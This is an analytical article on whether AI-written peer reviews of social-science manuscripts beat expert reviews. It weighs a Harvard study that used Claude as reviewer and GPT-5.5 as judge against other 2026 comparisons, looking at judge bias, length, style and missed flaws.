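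The researchers also checked whether Claude's references were relevant, since a real article can still be the wrong one to cite. They looked at a sample of the places where Claude used a reference, and found that 99 of the 100 they could assess were relevant to the point Claude was making. Given the sample size, the true share could be as low as about 95%. Claude might still recommend a relevant but minor study and leave out the article that everyone in the field would expect the author to discuss.

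### Errors the audit could not detect

A reviewer can describe a manuscript accurately and still give the author bad advice. The table lists invented criticisms of an imaginary paper that claims new public libraries reduced youth crime.

| Kind of failure | Example | Would the audit count it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the paper | The reviewer says the author never gives the number of towns, but the first table lists 212. | Yes |
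| Mistaken scientific judgment | The reviewer tells the author to hold library visits constant, which would remove part of the effect the paper is trying to measure. | No |
| Trivial comment | The reviewer points out that one appendix table has two decimal places and the next has three. | No, because it is true |
| Missed flaw | The towns that built libraries were also getting richer, and the reviewer doesn't notice. | No, because there is no statement to check |

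Recognizing a mistaken scientific judgment usually requires knowing the subject. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University criticize earlier studies for judging AI reviews by "shallow proxies," such as whether the AI gave a paper the same overall score as human reviewers. In their own study, scientists scored criticisms of Nature-family papers, and the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. In the rapidPeer audit, however, Claude made fewer errors than the experts.

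The two results are compatible. They come from different models and different fields, and the scientists judged whether a criticism was correct as well as whether the reviewer had described the paper accurately. An AI reviewer could report every number in a paper correctly and still recommend the wrong analysis.

新智元 concludes from the audit that the biggest objection to AI reviewing can barely stand any more. That is fair if the objection is that AI reviewers make things up about the paper, but it goes too far if the objection is that they give bad scientific advice. Bad advice could do more harm, because an author can dismiss a false statement about the paper in a minute but might spend months on an unnecessary analysis before realizing that the reviewer was mistaken.

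AI reviewers may be particularly prone to trivial comments. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 papers from four conferences on machine learning and language technology. Recent GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models' criticisms often concerned fine technical details that were not central to the paper. The pattern was similar whether Jiang used the models through a programming interface, as coding agents or on the web.

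If Claude made many statements about minor details in the rapidPeer study, this would have improved its score in the audit. A statement such as "Table A9 omits the standard errors" is easy to get right and counts as much as one about the main result. But Claude could not see the supplementary files, so it could not have drawn criticisms from an appendix in a separate file. Jiang's papers also come from a different field, and nobody has counted how many of Claude's statements about the 124 manuscripts concerned minor details. Such a count should use the matched reviews, because their prompt, unlike the tuned one, did not tell Claude to begin with the most important problems and avoid padding.

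Missed flaws are the hardest failure to measure, because someone first has to know what the flaws are. The error rate doesn't count them, so a blank review would have an error rate of zero. Claude's low rate did not come from saying little, since its reviews averaged slightly more statements than the experts' did, but they may still have missed the most serious problem in the paper.

Figures from CMU show that an AI reviewer can be more accurate but cover less. On a set of 78 papers, the university's AI reviewer had a precision of 95.5%, meaning that nearly all its criticisms counted as sound, but it averaged only 4.7 criticisms per paper. A rival system, OpenAIReview, averaged 18.6, with a precision of 57.6%. That works out to about 4.5 sound criticisms per paper for the CMU system and nearly 11 for OpenAIReview, although some of those may have repeated each other. An author with plenty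 of time might prefer the longer list, despite its eight or so bad criticisms.

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) treats accuracy and coverage as separate tasks for an AI reviewer. Its system, EquiReview-R, revises criticisms based on the evidence and looks for problems the review missed. The resulting reviews were shorter and better supported, without losing coverage of the important issues, so some of the trade-off in the CMU figures may be avoidable.

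Researchers can measure missed flaws by planting errors in the manuscripts, much as King and Worthington planted them in the reviews. Torres describes a test in which Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 357 errors of four types into real astrophysics and machine learning papers, then measured how many of them AI reviewers caught. The choice of model mattered most, with a gap of 50 percentage points between models given the same papers and prompts. Claude's low rate of false statements is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws Claude or another AI reviewer would catch. Running this test on rapidPeer manuscripts would require new human reviews, because the original experts read the papers without the planted errors.

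Reviewers can't detect some flaws from the manuscript alone. Torres also reports on an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science, 26 of which contained substantive coding errors. Rerunning the code reproduced the published results for 85% of the 110, but code with a mistake can produce the same wrong number every time. Neither Claude nor a human expert could reliably find such a mistake without the author's code.

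## Tests of other explanations for the AI's lead

GPT-5.5 could have preferred Claude's reviews for reasons other than quality, such as length or prose style. King and Worthington ran tests to rule out such explanations, and the AI reviews stayed ahead in all of them. The figures for these tests come from 新智元's report on the first version of the paper.

### Length

Language models often write at length, and a judge can mistake a long review for a thorough one. King and Worthington therefore looked separately at the 44 pairs in which the two reviews had similar word counts, and Claude's review won in every pair.

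GPT-5.5 did not consistently prefer the human review in any of the 134 pairs, so no subset of them could contain a human win. But Claude's wins in all 44 pairs of similar length are still good evidence against length as the main explanation. If GPT-5.5 had simply been choosing the longer review, its choices in these pairs would have been close to random, and Claude would have been very unlikely to win them all.

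The win count doesn't show how much of Claude's lead came from length, but the ratings could. For example, Claude's overall lead of 2.7 points could reflect a lead of 1.5 points in the 44 pairs and 3.3 points in the other 90. Length, or the thoroughness that often comes with it, would then account for a good part of the lead.

Reviews of the same length can also contain different numbers of points. If Claude made 12 suggestions in 900 words and the expert made six, GPT-5.5 may still have favored Claude's review for the number of suggestions. However, the experts in these 44 pairs may have been better than average. Only a third of the pairs were similar in length, so if Claude usually wrote more, these experts wrote the longest reviews.

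A word limit would have been a cleaner test of the effect of length. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) used one when comparing human and language-model summaries of scientific papers. Without the limit, the models' summaries were two to three times as long as the human ones. If Claude had matched the length of each expert review, the test could have used all 134 pairs.

### Writing style

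King and Worthington cite the same research as a reason to worry that AI judges favor AI prose. Laurito and colleagues took 109 products from a shopping website and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of them. They showed various models a human description and an AI description of the same product and asked which product to choose. In a second experiment, they used the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and asked which paper belonged in a literature review. Research assistants faced the same choices without knowing whether a person or a model had written each text.

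The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's text. The product figures are for one of the two prompts the researchers used to generate descriptions.

| Who chose | GPT-4's product description | GPT-4's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama-3-70b | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83% | 79% |
| Research assistants | 28% | 60% |

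The human figures are slightly too low for a fair comparison because the totals include "no preference" answers. Without those answers, the research assistants chose GPT-4's text 30% of the time for products and 65% for abstracts.

Both descriptions were of the same product, so the models had no good reason to recommend it more often when GPT-4 had described it. People mostly chose the human description, which makes it likely that the models were biased. Laurito and colleagues call the result for abstracts inconclusive, because people also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better. The models tested are several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 behaves, but they do show that the suspicion was worth testing.

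To test it, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in the style of an AI review while keeping the experts' arguments. None of the rewritten reviews won. Their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87, when it should have risen sharply if GPT-5.5 had been marking the experts down for their prose. (The 5.93 is a little below the 6.0 in the main results, perhaps because GPT-5.5 rated the reviews again for this test.)

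This test is probably the most convincing, but it depends on how well Claude rewrote the reviews. Claude might have softened a blunt criticism or dropped a remark that only a specialist would understand. If lost substance lowered the average rating by half a point and the change in style raised it by the same amount, the rating would hardly have moved. Even then, style would leave most of Claude's lead unexplained. A simple control would be to have Claude also rewrite its own reviews, keeping the AI style. Any drop in their ratings would show how much a review loses from rewriting alone.

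AI models do respond to style in a related task. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The changes were meant to be cosmetic, yet AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. But the rewriting model had seen an AI review of each paper, so it could adjust the text to the reviewer's complaints. Even if the two studies' scales are comparable, a 0.45-point gain would have closed only about a sixth of Claude's lead over the experts.

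### Weak human reviews

To test whether a few careless experts had pulled down the human average, King and Worthington took the highest-rated 40% of human reviews, which would be about 54, and picked the 28 pairs in which the human review came closest to Claude's. The human review again won none of them, and even the highest-rated human review was 0.7 points below the AI.

As with length, the main result already guaranteed that a selection of pairs would contain no human win. The 0.7-point gap is more informative because it is much smaller than the average gap of 2.7, so some experts came fairly close. If 新智元 is measuring from the average for Claude's tuned reviews, GPT-5.5 gave the best of the 134 expert reviews about 8.0, nearly the same as Claude's average when it had only the manuscript and the guidelines, without web search.

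This test is limited because GPT-5.5's own ratings determined which human reviews counted as strong. Suppose an expert writes half a page telling the author that another researcher published the same finding in 2014. A specialist might consider that the most valuable review in the collection, because it saves the author from submitting a paper with nothing new in it. GPT-5.5 might give it a 4 because it covers none of the other areas, which would keep it out of the top 40%. So the test shows that the reviews GPT-5.5 rated low didn't produce the whole result, but it can't detect good reviews that GPT-5.5 underrated.

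The survey of authors could provide a better selection of reviews. Most of the ratings were favorable, but some authors presumably chose "very high" and others only "high." If rapidPeer can match those answers to individual reviews, King and Worthington could repeat the comparison using only the reviews that authors rated most highly. These ratings are also imperfect, but they do not come from the judge whose reliability is in question.

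### Training data

If Claude's lead came partly from published articles in its training data, its reviews of older manuscripts should have scored higher than its reviews of recent ones. But the matched reviews averaged 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026.

The difference of 0.1 points is within the margin of error, which is about 0.2 points if ratings typically vary by half a point around their average and each group contains 40 manuscripts. Knowledge of the published versions might then have raised Claude's ratings on the older manuscripts by as much as 0.3 points. But Claude led the experts by about two points even on the newest manuscripts, so memory of published work can explain only a small part of its lead.

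Claude could have seen working-paper versions of some of the 2025 manuscripts, which would make the old and new groups more alike and hide part of any advantage. The older manuscripts might also have been harder to review, which would also hide part of it. King and Worthington could check for a difference in difficulty by comparing GPT-5.5's ratings of the human reviews over the same years. They write that the quality of the human reviews did not change over time, which makes a large difference unlikely.

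### Exchanging the reviewer and the judge

The main tests used one model to write the reviews and another to judge them, so the result might have been specific to that pair. King and Worthington therefore had Claude and GPT each write reviews and each act as judge, in 416 comparisons. AI reviews won more than 90% of the comparisons whichever model was judging. When the judges ranked five reviews of the same manuscript, the human review usually came last.

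The five reviews were presumably one by the expert and two by each AI model. If two judges each compared every human review with four AI reviews, 416 comparisons would cover 52 human reviews, or 26 if each order of presentation counts separately. So this test probably used less than half the corpus.

"More than 90%" is also slightly less one-sided than the main result, in which Claude won 98.5% of all pairs. As many as 41 of the 416 comparisons could have gone to the human review or ended without a consistent choice. GPT's reviews may have been weaker than Claude's, or Claude may have judged the experts more generously than GPT-5.5 did. Separate win rates for each combination of reviewer and judge would show which.

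Those four win rates would also show whether each model favored its own reviews. Let *W*(judge, reviewer) be the share of comparisons with human reviews that an AI reviewer wins under a given judge. The own-model premium is then

[*W*(Claude, Claude) − *W*(Claude, GPT)] − [*W*(GPT, Claude) − *W*(GPT, GPT)].

The first bracket is how much better Claude's reviews did than GPT's when Claude was the judge, and the second is the same difference when GPT was the judge. If Claude's reviews were simply better, both judges should prefer them by about the same margin, and the premium would be close to zero. A large positive premium would mean that at least one model was favoring its own work.

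Laurito and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 chose the AI abstract 77% of the time when GPT-4 had written it and 60% when GPT-3.5 had. GPT-3.5 chose it 70% and 52% of the time, respectively. The premium is (77 − 60) − (70 − 52), or −1 percentage point, so neither model seems to have favored its own abstracts. The calculation for the product descriptions in the table gives 11 points, which could be a modest preference or noise. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a 2026 reanalysis of the data, reports no detectable own-model premium.

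If models don't particularly favor their own text, a judge from the same company may be no more biased than one from a different company. But both may favor AI text in general. In the table above, models from three other developers chose GPT-4's abstracts 79% to 82% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 itself did. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, but that would not have removed a general preference for AI text, and neither would swapping Claude and GPT.

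### A shared taste in content

The restyling test is a good answer to the suspicion that GPT-5.5 simply favored AI prose. But a review also reflects its writer's choice of what to criticize, which restyling does not change. If an expert spent two pages on the theory, Claude's rewrite would still focus on the theory.

Models from different companies seem to make similar choices. The GPT and Claude models in Jiang's study focused on the appendix, while the human criticisms mainly concerned a paper's presentation and core idea. Baumann and colleagues compared whole reviews. They had AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers from ICLR 2026, then measured how similar the reviews of each paper were.

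To do this, they used a model that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning and wording have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two reviews, sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ), is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. For a paper with *m* reviews, the measure is the average over all pairs of reviews:

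IntraSim = [2 / (*m*(*m* − 1))] × Σ sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ), with the sum over all *i* < *j*.

The average was 0.811 for the human reviews and 0.882 for the AI reviews, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. The difference grew to 1.9 standard deviations when the researchers used only the weaknesses and questions in each review, so shared boilerplate in the summaries does not explain it. AI reviewers' scores for papers also correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

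Li's objection that AIs think alike is based on this work. But the experiments tested models as reviewers of papers, not as judges of other reviews, so they do not show that a model rates a review higher for making criticisms the model would have made itself.

If models do give such credit, the objection is serious. The developers of Claude and GPT-5.5 trained them to give similar kinds of help, so both may have learned to associate a good review with certain features, such as a request for another robustness check, a complaint about an undefined term and a comment on every table. Claude would then write reviews with these features, and GPT-5.5 would rate them highly. A human expert who left them out and argued instead that the paper's question was badly posed would lose to Claude even if the expert was right.

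A simple equation shows why the tests above can't answer this objection. Claude's lead in an AI judge's ratings can be written as

*L* = *Q* + *T* + *S* + *O*,

where *Q* is the real difference in quality, *T* is extra credit for the kind of content that language models in general prefer, *S* is extra credit for AI prose, and *O* is the judge's favoritism toward its own model. Restyling the human reviews removes most of *S*. Using a judge from another company removes *O*. Neither changes *T*, so a judge with *Q* = 2.7 and *T* = 0 would produce the same ratings as one with *Q* = 0 and *T* = 2.7. Supplying the manuscript does not separate the two either.

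A taste peculiar to language models is probably not the whole explanation, because the three former editors also mostly chose the AI reviews. Laurito and colleagues attribute bias to AI judges only where they choose AI text more often than people do. In the rapidPeer study, GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 99% of its individual choices and the editors did so in 87%, an excess of about 12 percentage points. That figure is rough because there were only three editors. In the study by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4's excess was also about 12 points for abstracts, where the researchers were unsure whether there was any bias, but 58 points for products.

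The claim audit is further evidence that some of the AI's lead is real, at least in accuracy, because a statement that contradicts the manuscript is wrong regardless of the judge's preferences.

The models may also be less alike than the objection implies. A correlation of 0.49 means that one AI reviewer's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 published articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for every one. This suggests that two models don't automatically agree, but it only partly answers the objection, because models that differ this much in severity might still look for the same things in a paper.

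Baumann and colleagues' measure of similarity mixes wording with content. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Some of the similarity between AI reviews therefore comes from stock phrases rather than shared opinions.

### How to tell taste from quality

Planted flaws are one way to separate *Q* from *T*, because the researchers know in advance what a good reviewer should find. Hamroun added one methodological or statistical flaw to each article, and the four models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. To test an AI judge the same way, researchers could collect human and AI reviews of manuscripts with planted flaws and look at the pairs in which only the human reviewer found the flaw. If GPT-5.5 usually chose the human review in those pairs, its judgments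 would reflect the quality of the reviews. If it still chose the AI review nearly every time, its judgments would depend much more on taste.

That test would require new human reviews, but King and Worthington could run an easier version with the reviews they already have. A specialist would read a manuscript and mark the most important correct criticism in Claude's review. The researchers would then replace that criticism with two or three trivial comments of the same total length and have GPT-5.5 rate the review again. If GPT-5.5 recognizes quality, its rating should drop noticeably. If the rating stayed the same or rose, GPT-5.5 would be giving high ratings to reviews because they look like good ones.

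Measuring *T* directly would require specialists to rate individual comments. Researchers could split the human and AI reviews into separate comments, rewrite them all in one style, mix them together and have the specialists and GPT-5.5 rate each one with its source hidden. If the specialists' ratings averaged 6 for both groups, but GPT-5.5's averaged 8 for Claude's comments and 6 for the experts', the two-point difference would estimate the models' shared taste. If both rated Claude's comments two points higher, the lead would appear to reflect real quality.

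This would take a lot of work, but it would be feasible. The scientists who scored 2,960 criticisms of Nature-family papers spent 469 hours on them, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. At that rate, if each pair of reviews contains 15 comments, rating 40 pairs would take about 95 hours.

Specialists also have their own tastes, and an economist may undervalue a comment that a sociologist would find essential. Having two specialists rate each comment would show how much they disagree, but it would double the hours required. Planted flaws largely avoid this problem, but they only test error-finding. They can't show whether GPT-5.5 recognizes good advice about theory or framing, the two areas where an expert's judgment is hardest to check against a known answer.

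## How other comparisons of AI and human reviews came out

Several other teams compared AI and human reviews in 2026, mostly with human judges, and their results conflict. Two journal editors who did not know the source of the reviews rated the AI ones higher, as did authors at a large AI conference. Life-science authors preferred the human reviews of their papers on most criteria. Scientists who judged each criticism separately found that AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but raised more important points.

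### Editors and scientists as judges

A cardiology study comes closest to Harvard's test with three former editors. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 77 human reviews and 41 AI reviews of 40 manuscripts from one journal, half accepted and half rejected. Two investigators reworked all 118 reviews by hand into a single template so that the layout would not reveal the source. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria.

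The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The researchers report that the AI reviews did better on five of the seven criteria: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. Their table shows a sixth statistically significant difference, in how well the reviewer had understood the manuscript, leaving only politeness without one. The AI reviews averaged about 1.9 out of 2 on six of the criteria, so they were nearly always satisfactory, but such a coarse scale can't distinguish a good review from an outstanding one.

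Zancanaro and colleagues also compared the reviewers' recommendations with the journal's final decisions. The AI agreed with the journal on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and the majority of human reviewers did so on 23 of the 32 without a tied vote (71.9%). The researchers call the AI "non-inferior" on this measure, which is too strong because the margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points either way, so the AI could be considerably worse. However, the comparison favored the human reviewers, because the editor presumably read their reviews before deciding.

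The AI systems in this study ran in "deep research" mode, which searches the web, and all 40 articles have since appeared in print. They may therefore have found later versions of some manuscripts, as Claude may have done in the Harvard study's tuned condition.

The judges in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the Carnegie Mellon study of Nature-family papers, had much more information to base their judgments on. Each judge was a scientist in the paper's subfield, who rated individual criticisms from its human reviewers and from three AI models, and named the best and worst human reviewer. The models could read the supplementary files and the code, and could search the web, except for the publishers' sites.

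| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported | Whole review at least as good as the best human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% | – |

In the middle column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer is too large to attribute to chance. The AI models did well there mainly because of their ratings for significance, which was also the hardest quality to judge. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time, though significance had three levels and correctness had two.

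The percentages also don't show how many useful criticisms each review contained. The AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. The best human made an average of about 5.0 criticisms per review that met all three standards, and GPT-5.2 made about 2.4, based on the study's totals divided by its 109 assessments. An author would have found a larger share of GPT-5.2's review useful but would have got about twice as much useful advice from the best human. This may be why GPT-5.2 did less well when the scientists judged whole reviews. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.2's criticisms would have been as good beyond the first five.

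Writing in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok are more skeptical of AI reviewers. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context, and that meaningful review still needs people.

Another weakness of AI reviewers is that even different models tend to make the same criticisms. The Carnegie Mellon researchers paired criticisms from different reviews of the same paper. They estimated that 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% from two human reviewers. A journal would therefore lose more variety by replacing three human reviewers with three AI models than by replacing only one.

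### Authors as judges

The largest comparison took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that entered full review. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, from the problem it addressed to its significance, then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The AI reviews were labeled as such and gave no score or recommendation.

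Authors and program committee members (who review the papers and recommend decisions) could rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). The human reviews were rated less likely to overemphasize minor issues (0.38), make technical errors (0.22) or offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Harvard's claim audit found the opposite on errors, with the human experts making more false statements than Claude.

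The survey drew 5,834 responses, but only 575 were from authors rating an AI review. Those cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and authors with strong opinions about AI may have been especially likely to answer. Committee members supplied about 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews, so the overall figures would exaggerate the AI's lead if authors generally rate reviews more harshly than committee members do. But the AI reviews also did well when Biswas and colleagues separated the two groups, and authors favored them more strongly than committee members did.

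Authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, whose scores could get a paper rejected. The AI reviews could be just as critical without giving the paper a low score. Resentment is probably not the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Authors in the life sciences reached the opposite conclusion. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (*How do authors want to use AI for review?*, 2026) surveyed researchers whose papers had gone through Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints without deciding whether to accept them. Each author received an AI review from a system called qed to compare with the human reviews. The 109 authors who rated the reviews scored the human ones higher on five of seven qualities, including insight, detail and use of evidence, and scored the two about equally on clarity and politeness.

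Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed, and Lemberger runs Review Commons, so the researchers had a stake in both sides. The authors also knew which review came from the AI. Its format was a diagram of the paper's claims and the gaps in them, which looked nothing like an ordinary report.

A bigger problem is that Lemberger and colleagues compared one AI review with all of a paper's human reviews combined, typically three. Suppose each of three human reviewers finds 40% of a paper's serious problems, independently of the others. Together they will find 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. An AI reviewer that finds 60% would find more than any one of them but fewer than the three together. Human reviewers seem to find largely different problems, judging by the 3% overlap at Carnegie Mellon. So this result is good evidence that qed could not replace three human reviews, but weak evidence about whether it was worse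 than one.

Li cites both surveys and concludes that AI reviews are generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers." That conclusion fits the Review Commons survey better than the AAAI one. Li acknowledges that the AAAI authors preferred the AI reviews on more criteria, but gives more weight to the weaknesses respondents described in written comments. The most common complaint was that the AI misjudged a paper's novelty and significance, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. Those complaints matter, but they come from only 320 usable comments, and dissatisfied people are more likely to comment.

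### Fluent reviews and an AI judge

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three AI models review 50 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 31 from the journal *Nature Communications*. GPT-5 was then given each manuscript and rated every review from 1 to 7, including the ones it had written.

| Reviewer | ICLR rating | ICLR length in words | *Nature Communications* rating | *Nature Communications* length in words |
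|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 3,447 | 6.3 | 1,306 |
| Qwen3 | 5.8 | 2,579 | 5.9 | 913 |
| Llama 4 | 3.5 | 1,893 | 3.0 | 992 |
| Human | 3.5 | 454 | 4.6 | 550 |

GPT-5 gave its own reviews an average of 5.0 out of 5 for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness. The scores hardly varied, so they cannot be used to tell which of those reviews are better.

Fichtl and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the weaknesses raised by a paper's human reviewers appeared in each review. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of them, compared with 27% for one human reviewer measured against the others. But GPT-5 raised a median of 36 points per review, while human reviewers raised 11. To correct for this, the researchers calculated the average coverage of all possible sets of *K* weaknesses from a review, where *K* was the average number of weaknesses per human reviewer for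 that paper. GPT-5, which had a large lead in the ratings, then did about as well as a human reviewer, so its advantage in coverage came mostly from writing more.

This check has its own bias, because the human reviewers' list is the standard and a real flaw that they all missed doesn't count. Some of GPT-5's extra points were nontrivial. It covered 46% of the human reviewers' essential concerns but only 12% of their minor ones.

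The study is also evidence that a fluent review can be poorly grounded in the manuscript, but this was mainly a problem with Llama 4, which seldom pointed to a particular figure, table or section and readily recommended publication. GPT-5 cited specific parts of the manuscript more often than the human reviewers did. The newsletter Scalene describes similarly mixed results from PRAIB, a test of five models. In that test, the AI reviews were longer than the human ones and gave papers higher scores, but often missed weaknesses that the human reviewers had noted.

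### Whether the judges explain the conflict

The studies differ from Harvard's, and from each other, in several ways at once.

| Study | Judges | AI reviewer | Human reviewers | Field | Better reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | Claude Opus 4.8 | Paid experts | Social science | AI |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Two editors | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Journal reviewers | Cardiology | AI |
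| Biswas and colleagues | Authors and committee members | GPT-5 in several stages | Conference reviewers | AI | AI on six of nine criteria |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Scientists in the same subfield | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro | Journal reviewers | Physical, biological and health sciences | Mixed |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Authors | qed | Usually three preprint reviewers combined | Life sciences | Human |
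| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 | Conference and journal reviewers | Mostly AI | GPT-5 and Qwen3, but not Llama 4 |

The type of judge cannot explain the conflicting results on its own, because authors preferred AI reviews at AAAI and human reviews at Review Commons. How well the judges knew the papers cannot fully explain them either. The Carnegie Mellon scientists and the Review Commons authors knew the papers well and were less favorable to AI reviews than the editors were, but the AAAI authors knew their own papers just as well yet preferred AI reviews.

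The type of judge may explain how one-sided a result looks. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the chance that a random AI review scores higher than a random human one is

Φ[(*m*ₐ − *m*ₕ) / √(*s*ₐ² + *s*ₕ²)],

where *m* is a group's average score, *s* is its standard deviation, the subscripts stand for AI and human, and Φ converts the result into a probability. For the two cardiology editors this comes to about 80%. For GPT-5 rating its own reviews against human ones, it is 91% on the *Nature Communications* papers and 99.7% on the ICLR papers. These figures are rough, since many of the AI reviews were close to the maximum score, but the rapidPeer study has the same pattern, with 87% for the editors and 99% for GPT-5.5. AI judges seem to agree with editors about which side is better while making the contest look more lopsided.

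### The age and setup of the model

Changing the model that writes the reviews can reverse the result, even with the same papers and judge. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 beat the human reviewers at both venues, while Llama 4 tied with them on the ICLR papers and lost on the others. GPT-5 was also the judge and may have favored its own reviews, but it rated those of Qwen3, a model from another developer, well above the human ones too.

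The choice of model also affects verdicts on papers. Human reviewers gave the ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, and all three models scored them higher. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, but its scores still tended to rise and fall with the human ones (a correlation of 0.62). Llama 4 and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9, and their scores had no significant correlation with the human ones. In the cardiology study, however, AI reviewers were slightly harsher than human reviewers, recommending rejection 41% of the time compared with 36%.

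Opus 4.8 is newer than any model named in these studies, so Harvard's strong result may partly reflect progress in AI. In the Carnegie Mellon study, Opus 4.5 matched or beat the best human reviewer on about a third of the papers. Harvard's editors chose Opus 4.8 in 26 of 30 judgments, but they compared it with a single expert rather than the best of several, and they didn't read the papers. Given these differences, the improvement due to the newer model could be anywhere from small to very large.

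How the developers set up each system may explain why the two groups of authors disagreed better than the age of the models does. The training data for GPT-5 ended on 30 September 2024 and the data for qed on 26 October 2024, less than a month apart. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in published papers and found that their multi-stage system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. A well-designed procedure can therefore improve an AI reviewer a great deal without a newer model.

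### How the human reviewers were recruited and paid

The choice of human reviewers can also determine whether AI does better. In the Carnegie Mellon study, all three AI models produced a clearly larger share of good criticisms than a paper's worst human reviewer, but only GPT-5.2's share was clearly larger than the best reviewer's. In Fichtl and colleagues' ratings, GPT-5 led the human reviewers by 3.2 points on the ICLR papers and 1.7 on the *Nature Communications* papers, mainly because the journal's reviewers got higher ratings than the conference's. The papers covered fairly similar subjects, since the researchers had picked journal papers with AI-related words in their titles. The journal's reviewers may have been better, but the two venues also use different review forms, and all the journal papers had been accepted.

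Differences in reviewer experience could help explain why the two groups of authors disagreed. AAAI-26 needed a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that such growth can bring in less experienced reviewers. The AI was compared with weaker human reviews there than at Review Commons, where combining three reports gave the human side a further advantage.

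It does not explain Harvard's result, because rapidPeer's well-paid experts should have been harder to beat than ordinary reviewers, yet Claude beat them by the widest margin of any comparison. Paying reviewers may not improve their reviews much. Scalene cites a trial at a biology journal in which paid review led to faster first decisions without reducing quality. Alternatively, the experts may have written better reviews than ordinary reviewers do, but a stronger model and an AI judge outweighed that advantage.

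### The field

AI reviewers might do better in computer science, where the paper itself contains much of what a reviewer needs to check, than in a field that depends on unwritten laboratory practice. The Carnegie Mellon scientists traced most of the AI models' incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses, including a poor grasp of a subfield's methods. Li also argues that spotting planted errors, which AI does well, has little in common with reviewing a typical life-science paper.

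But the research field alone cannot explain the results, because biomedical studies had opposite findings. The cardiology editors preferred AI reviews, while the authors in the Review Commons survey preferred human ones. Those studies also used different judges and AI systems, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the field.

*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* is the closest match to the Harvard study in both field and payment of reviewers. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate social science papers, and the researchers had GPT-5 Pro evaluate 47 of the same papers using essentially the same criteria. They tested whether the model's evaluations were comparable to the experts' in structure and content. This doesn't measure which evaluations are more useful, because an AI review that differs from an expert's could be better or worse.

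### Changing one thing at a time

The choice of model and the choice of human reviewers can each reverse a result, because both have done so within a single study. The evidence cannot show how much either contributed to Harvard's result, or separate the effect of the field from that of the judges.

Researchers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, the people who wrote the rapidPeer manuscripts could rate Claude's matched reviews alongside the human ones, without knowing which was which. This would change the judges while keeping the same model, experts and field. Many of these judges would remember their human review, so the blinding would work best for recent manuscripts.

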